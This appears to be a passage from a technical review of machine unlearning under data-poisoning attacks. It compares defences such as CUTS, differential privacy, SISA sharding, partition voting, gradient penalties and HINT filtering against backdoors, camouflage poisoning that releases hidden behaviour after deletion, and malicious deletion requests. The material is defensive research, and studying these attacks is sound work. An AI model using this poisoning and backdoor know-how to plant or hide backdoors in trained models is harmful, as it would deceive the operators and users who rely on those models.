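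Mozafari and colleagues report that CUTS nearly eliminates backdoors with little loss of accuracy. In one comparison, CUTS averaged a score of 78.0, compared with 57.4 for Potion and 89.1 for a model trained only on clean data. The comparison favours CUTS, because the researchers had to adapt Potion to work without the original data. Even so, Potion kept more accuracy when 2% of the data was poisoned.

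*Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) aims for a single unlearning method that works on all kinds of corrupted data. The published results don't yet establish one best method, because each method starts from different information. Potion needs some of the poisoned training examples, Δ-Influence needs a wrong prediction and the full training set, and CUTS needs a good description of the corruption. An operator with all of this information could use Δ-Influence to find the poison and then retrain the model, which avoids relying on an approximate repair but takes the most computation.

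### Suppressing a behaviour or removing its cause

A low attack success rate doesn't prove that a method has removed the poison's influence. The method may have suppressed the behaviour, so the model no longer shows it on the tested inputs but still contains what it learned. CUTS, for example, chooses its correction by measuring the attack's success rate, which doesn't distinguish removal from suppression.

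Yoon and colleagues describe a language model that has learned to reason from mathematical solutions its developer had no right to use. Training the model to refuse the questions in that dataset would make it appear to have forgotten them. But the data would still influence the model if it had also taught the model to solve other difficult problems that a model retrained without the data could not solve.

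The decisive test is therefore to compare the unlearned model with one trained without the data, on behaviour that the data would have affected. A model that refuses every question about the deleted material can do badly on this test, because a retrained model may still answer some partly correctly. TOFU, the set of questions about fictitious authors, originally came with such a test, which compares how much probability the unlearned and retrained models give to correct answers relative to wrong ones. Yoon and colleagues point out that several later papers used TOFU without the retrained model and counted a failure to answer as success.

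Trying to bring the behaviour back can reveal suppression with less effort. Yoon and colleagues cite studies in which a little further training, or storing the parameters at lower precision, recovered information that a model had supposedly forgotten. Similarly, the fine-tuned backdoor in the previous section returned when the operator deleted the camouflage. Passing such a test is weaker evidence than failing it, because another method might still recover the behaviour. A model can also relearn a behaviour that unlearning had really removed, so a fair test gives the retrained model the same further training.

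Testing with Gaussian poison requires no retrained model, because the score it should have after perfect unlearning can be calculated mathematically. An operator could add the poison to a small part of the training data, unlearn those examples later and measure what remains. A filter that blocks certain outputs would not change the score, because the test uses the gradient of the model behind the filter. However, the test covers only the noise that the operator added, and the results for Gradient Cancelling show that a good score on one kind of poison does not guarantee a good score on another.

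None of these tests can confirm that an operator has removed poison they have not found, because if they remove only the known poison and retrain, the model may still have the backdoor.

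## Limiting what any one example can do

An operator who can't be sure of finding every planted example can still act before any deletion request arrives to limit how much a single example can change the model. Some of these limits are proven to hold for every possible example, including one an attacker has optimised. Others depend on spotting examples that look too influential, and are supported only by experiments.

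### Clipping and noise

Differential privacy applies the inequality that defines approximate unlearning to training itself. In the standard definition, which Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025) give in *Abstract Gradient Training*, a training procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and every set S of possible models,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

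The usual way to train a network with this guarantee is DP-SGD, which changes each training step in two ways. It clips every example's gradient $g_i$ to a maximum length C, then adds normally distributed noise to the sum:

$$\sum_i g_i\,\min\!\Big(1,\frac{C}{\|g_i\|}\Big) + \sigma C\,\xi$$

Here ξ is a vector of independent standard normal numbers and σ sets the noise level. No example can contribute more than C to a step, and the noise makes a contribution of that size hard to detect.

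Clipping alone weakens some planted examples. In the earlier regression with 99 points at (1, 1) and a planted point at (10, 11), ordinary training gives a slope of 1.0503. If C is 1, the planted point's gradient is clipped to size 1, so training settles where 99(t − 1) = 1, at a slope of about 1.0101. This removes about four fifths of the planted point's effect on the slope. But if the attacker instead plants a hundred copies of (1, 1.1), each copy's gradient near the minimum is only about 0.05, so clipping has no effect and the slope is again 1.0503.

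*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) measures the effects of clipping and noise separately. Noor, Lyu and Jiang fine-tuned four small language models on data containing 800 email addresses and phone numbers, each repeated between 1 and 50 times. They gave each model the text before an address or number and checked whether the model completed it correctly. The table shows the lowest tested number of repetitions at which they recovered at least half of the addresses and numbers.

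| Model | Ordinary training | Clipping only | Clipping and noise (ε = 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10 | 50 | Not reached |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 20 | Not reached |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 50 | Not reached |
| VaultGemma-1B | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |

With noise, they recovered nothing from any model, even at 50 repetitions. But these were ordinary contact details that nobody had optimised to influence the model.

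### One planted example or many

Attackers usually plant more than one example. Applying the definition k times, changing one example each time, gives a bound for k planted examples:

$$\Pr[M(D_k)\in S] \le e^{k\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D_0)\in S] + \delta\,\frac{e^{k\varepsilon}-1}{e^{\varepsilon}-1}$$

Suppose that a model trained on clean data with (ε, δ)-differential privacy has a 1% chance of making the attacker's chosen mistake, and that δ is small enough to ignore. If ε is 2, one planted example can raise that chance to at most 7.4%, and two can raise it to at most 54.6%. With three, the bound is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. If ε is 0.1, the bound becomes useless at 47 examples. For the bound to limit the effect of the 300 poisoned images in *Hidden Poison*, ε would have to be below about 0.015.

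The bound therefore can't explain Noor and colleagues' result. With 50 copies and ε = 5, the bound allows the probability to grow by a factor of $e^{250}$, yet the attack recovered nothing. Noise can evidently protect against far more copies than the theorem covers, but an operator can't count on this when an attacker has designed the examples.

The guarantee also helps with deletion requests, because a privately trained model is already close to one retrained without any one example. Sosnin and colleagues note this, but add that private training often reduces accuracy too much. In principle, the operator could leave the model unchanged after a deletion, giving an attacker no update to exploit. After k deletions the guarantee weakens from ε to kε, whether the examples are crafted or ordinary.

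The same limit applies to camouflage attacks. If the operator retrains with differential privacy after deleting the camouflage, k is the number of poisoned examples still in the data. A handful can't have much effect if ε is small, but hundreds might.

### What the noise costs in accuracy

In *VaultGemma*, Google researchers Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025) trained a one-billion-parameter language model entirely with DP-SGD. The privacy guarantee has an ε of at most 2 and applies to one sequence of 1,024 tokens. Repeated sequences count separately, so the guarantee is weaker for text that appears more than once, and the training mixture could include the same document up to seven times. An attacker who posts a text on many web pages would weaken the guarantee in the same way.

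The noise matters less when each step averages over more examples, so the researchers used about 518,000 sequences per step. The model still did much worse than Gemma 3 1B, an ordinary model of similar size. The table gives scores in percent.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-E (easy science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a text continues) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
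| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

VaultGemma performs closer to GPT-2, from 2019, than to Gemma 3. Privacy may not explain the whole gap with Gemma 3, because VaultGemma uses the older training data and recipe of Gemma 2. The researchers checked about a million training samples and found none that the model had memorised. In an announcement also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) add that the noise added for privacy makes training less stable.

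Adding noise only in a later training stage can reduce accuracy less. *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy* (2026) applies this approach to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for good answers. On two sets of mathematics problems, private training kept 85% and 90% of the improvement that ordinary training gave. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, it kept only 45%. Tightening ε from 8 to 1 lowered accuracy on one of the mathematics sets by about 0.6 points, but the total improvement on that set was less than three points.

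The noise makes it harder for a model to learn from rare accurate examples as well as from planted ones. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the language model GPT-J on Wikipedia articles, including new ones about AI. They then had it write articles on those AI topics and measured the share of its claims that the original articles supported. The share was 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning, 33.8% with ε at 16 and 31.6% with ε at 8, the stricter setting. Before any fine-tuning it was 32.9%, so the model seems to have learned almost nothing about the new topics at the stricter setting. In a separate experiment, a privately trained model learned a fact only after it appeared several times.

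There is little direct evidence on how well differential privacy defends against attacks that use unlearning. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) tested it against one such attack, which identifies training data. Differential privacy stopped the attack, but the researchers warn that it may make the model unusable.

### Separate shards

SISA, the sharded retraining described earlier, uses each example to train only one of several models and combines the models' predictions, for instance by majority vote. The amount of retraining after a deletion depends on where the example is stored, not on what it contains, so an attacker gains nothing by crafting an example that is hard to unlearn.

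An attacker can still cause a lot of retraining by deleting ordinary examples from many shards. If an operator with M shards assigns examples at random, a request for n examples affects on average

$$M\left[1-\left(1-\tfrac{1}{M}\right)^{n}\right]$$

of them. With ten shards, a request for 20 examples affects 8.8 on average. S K, Devarajan and colleagues (2026), in *IDSISA*, report that a typical request affects eight or nine out of ten. They use influence scores to group examples that people are likely to delete together, which reduces the number to between two and five. But in their CIFAR-10 experiment, one deletion took 81 minutes, while training all the ordinary SISA shards from scratch took only 60.

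Each model in SISA learns from less data, which can reduce accuracy. Jasiorski, Klonowski and Woźniak (2025) found in *How to Protect Models against Adversarial Unlearning?* that using three shards initially lowered accuracy by less than 0.7 percentage points on three image datasets. As they increased the share of training data deleted from 5% to 30%, SISA's accuracy fell steadily, while a single retrained model's accuracy barely changed. An attacker who can get enough data deleted could therefore do more damage to a sharded system than to a single model.

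### Certified protection by majority vote

An operator can also use sharding to prove that a small number of planted examples did not change a prediction. Sosnin and colleagues cite Levine and Feizi's 2020 work among the methods that do this. A fixed rule assigns each example to a shard based only on the example itself, so adding or deleting one example changes only one shard's data and at most one vote.

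Suppose that 50 shard models vote on an image, with 35 for "stop sign" and 15 for "speed limit". An attacker does the most damage by turning "stop sign" votes into "speed limit" votes, because each one narrows the gap by two. After nine changes, the result is 26 to 24 and the prediction is the same. A tenth makes it 25 to 25, and the outcome depends on the rule for ties. In general, if the winner has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up has $n_2$, the prediction is safe against k planted examples as long as

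$$k < \frac{n_1-n_2}{2}$$

The proof holds however the attacker designed the examples, and whether or not the attacker later requests a deletion. With at most nine poisoned examples, deleting their camouflage can't change this prediction from what it would have been on clean data. Training must be repeatable, with fixed random choices, so that a shard with the same data always casts the same vote.

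The guarantee covers far fewer examples than most attacks use. If the 300 poisoned images in *Hidden Poison* were spread at random over 50 shards, almost every shard would get some, and the poison would still make up about 0.6% of each shard's data. To guarantee a prediction against 300 images, the operator would need at least 601 shards and a unanimous vote. With CIFAR-10, each model would then train on only about 83 images.

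In *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Deep Learning Models against Malicious Unlearning*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2023) attack more shards than the vote can tolerate. Their attacker asks the operator to replace training images with slightly altered copies, claiming for example that the originals are noisy. With five shards, three changed votes can overturn even a unanimous result, so they attacked three shards. When they altered 10% of the training examples, the system made the chosen mistake in 97.5% of attempts. Random alterations rarely worked. Refusing unverified copies would block this attack, but not the delayed poisoning attack described earlier, which used planted training data and also worked against SISA.

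The grouping in *IDSISA* would undermine the voting proof. It assigns each example to a shard by comparing it with the rest of the data, so a planted example could move others to different shards. S K and colleagues also train each updated shard partly on the predictions of the others, which could spread poison between shards. They prove that retraining every shard connected in this way restores the deletion guarantee, but that doesn't help if the operator hasn't found the poison.

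Sosnin and colleagues need only one model. Their method follows it through training and keeps a range for each parameter that contains every value the parameter could take under any permitted change to the data. If all the parameter values in the final ranges give the same prediction, no permitted change can alter it. The ranges can be much wider than necessary, so the method may fail to certify a prediction that is safe. The method checks a training procedure but doesn't itself make the model less sensitive.

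### Penalising large gradients

Clipping limits how much an example can move the model in each training step, but the example's gradient can still be large when training ends. In the regression example, the planted point's gradient has a size of 4.97 after ordinary training and 8.99 after training with clipping, because clipping stops the model from fitting the point. If the operator then takes an ascent step of size 0.1 without clipping, the slope falls to 0.55 in the ordinary model and 0.11 in the clipped one, whereas retraining would give 1. An operator who clips during training should therefore clip during unlearning too.

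In *Efficient Machine Unlearning via Influence Approximation*, Liu and colleagues observed the same effect in a ResNet-18 network. Clipping left some examples with even larger gradients than ordinary training did. They instead add a penalty on each example's gradient to the training loss:

$$\ell_{GR}(z,\theta) = \ell(z,\theta) + \alpha\,\|\nabla_\theta \ell(z,\theta)\|$$

where α sets the strength of the penalty. This did produce smaller gradients, and training needed one to three fewer passes through the data, although each pass takes more computation.

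An example's gradient can be small because the model has adapted to fit it, so a small gradient doesn't mean that the example has little effect on the model. In the regression example, a penalty with α = 1 raises the slope from 1.0503 to 1.0553, towards the planted point. The point's gradient shrinks to 4.47, and the same ascent step now gives a slope of 0.61 instead of 0.55. The penalty makes the ascent step less harmful, but it increases the planted point's influence until someone deletes the point.

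Liu and colleagues came closest to testing an attack when they deleted outliers from SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs. When their full method deleted a random 5% of the data, the model's accuracy differed from a retrained model's by 0.09 points. Deleting 587 outliers, about 1% of the data, left a gap of 1.41 points. The three other methods in that comparison had gaps of 1.20 to 1.75 points, so the penalty gave no clear advantage in accuracy. Liu and colleagues did not test examples crafted by an attacker.

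Random deletions can also be a poor guide to the worst case for privacy. *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning* (2025) argues that models memorise some examples much more than others and finds that tests on random examples tend to underestimate how much unlearning leaks.

### Filtering and altering influential examples

An operator can also look for highly influential examples before or during training. *HINT* (Van, Carey and Wu, 2023) keeps these examples but alters their pixels slightly. It ranks the training images by their estimated influence on the loss for 1,000 trusted images. It then changes the pixels of the highest-ranked images to lower that loss, using the same Koh and Liang formula for altered features that an attacker would use to raise it.

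Tests of HINT used 490 poisoned CIFAR-10 images, 1% of the training set, and four attacks that each target one picture. Each attack succeeded in at least four of five trials without a defence, and in at most one with HINT. Gradient matching, the technique behind Witches' Brew, was one of the four and never succeeded against HINT.

Van and colleagues concede that influence estimates can be inaccurate for deep networks, but argue that the ranking is good enough for choosing examples. An attacker might be able to avoid a high rank, for example with a backdoor in an unused direction. Their experiments didn't include deletions, so they don't show whether the method would find poison hidden by camouflage.

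Qian and colleagues' defence looks for unusual gradients instead. Within each class, it groups examples with similar gradients and removes the influence of isolated ones. In their attack on three of five shards, with 10% of the training examples altered, the defence reduced the attack's success rate from 97.5% to 2.5% and raised accuracy from 61.2% to 71.1%. In a test on pictures of dogs and fish, with a first-order update and 4% of examples altered, it reduced the success rate from 65% to zero but lowered accuracy from 88.6% to 82.7%, probably because it also removed useful unaltered examples. The attacker did not try to imitate the gradients of ordinary examples in either test.

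Honest but unusual examples remain a problem for any such filter. The 587 outliers in SVHN came from an ordinary dataset with no planted examples. Ramesh and colleagues' results suggest a similar problem for text, where a single document may be the only source of a new fact. Altering an influential example is less drastic than removing it, but an honest contributor may still object if the operator weakens the rare information that made their example useful.

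### Repair after a compulsory deletion

Sometimes the law requires a deletion that the operator knows will harm the model. Jasiorski and colleagues propose repairing the model afterwards, a process they call healing. For each deleted image, the operator looks for a similar image, or "twin", in a reserve, then trains the model further on the retain set and the twins.

They held 30% of the training data in reserve, deleted 25 images and tried two approximate updates. One uses influence functions, and the other, Fisher unlearning, adds noise scaled to how sensitive the model is to each parameter. In a harder test on MNIST, they deleted the 25 images with the worst model outputs. The table shows accuracy in percent, using the best choice of twins or none for the repaired model.

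| Data and update | Retrained model | After deletion | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Fisher | 91.0 | 66.8 | 91.4 |
| CIFAR-10, influence | 91.0 | 80.3 | 91.2 |
| MNIST, hard case, Fisher | 98.7 | 78.2 | 98.9 |
| MNIST, hard case, influence | 98.7 | 11.7 | 87.7 |

Most of the recovery seems to come from the extra training. On CIFAR-10 after the influence update, the best result used no twins. In the hardest case, adding random images from the reserve restored accuracy to 92.7%, higher than with any choice of twins. The repairs in the table took at least half as many passes through the data as the original training. On CIFAR-10, even a single pass, a fifth of the original training, brought accuracy to between 90% and 91%.

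The model also can't learn from the reserve until a deletion happens. And if a twin is very similar to the deleted image, it may restore some of what the operator was supposed to remove. Jasiorski and colleagues acknowledge this paradox and suggest that the approach suits cases where unlearning is a formal requirement. It may satisfy someone who withdraws a licence for an ordinary photograph, but not someone who wants a private fact erased. Repair also trains on the retain set, so operators can't rely on it to remove a backdoor that a deletion has released.

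### How the defences compare

The table compares these defences against an attacker's four aims. "Proved" means a theorem covers every possible planted example within the stated limits, and "measured" means the evidence comes from experiments.

| Defence | Raising the cost of deletion | Damaging accuracy | Releasing hidden behaviour | Surviving deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Differential privacy | Proved if the operator makes no update; the guarantee weakens with each deletion | Proved for a few planted examples; no test found | Proved for a few poisoned examples if retraining is also private; no test found | Proved for a few planted examples; measured only for repeated contact details |
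| SISA | Proved: one deleted example affects one shard, but large requests can affect most shards | Measured: attacks with altered or planted data still work | No protection, because the poison stays in the retain set | Proved if the forget set contains all the poison and requests don't depend on the model |
| Partition voting | Proved: same as SISA | Proved for each prediction if k is less than half the winning margin; no test found | Proved within the same limit; no test found | Proved within the same limit; no test found |
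| Gradient penalty | No test found | Measured for natural outliers, without a clear benefit; no test found for crafted examples | No test found | No test found |
| Filtering or altering unusual examples | No test found | Measured: gradient filtering stopped most attacks with altered data | No test found for HINT or gradient filtering | Measured only for poisoning without deletion |
| Repair after deletion | Adds computation | Measured: usually restores accuracy, but only partly in the hardest case | No test found; the poison stays in the retain set | No test found |
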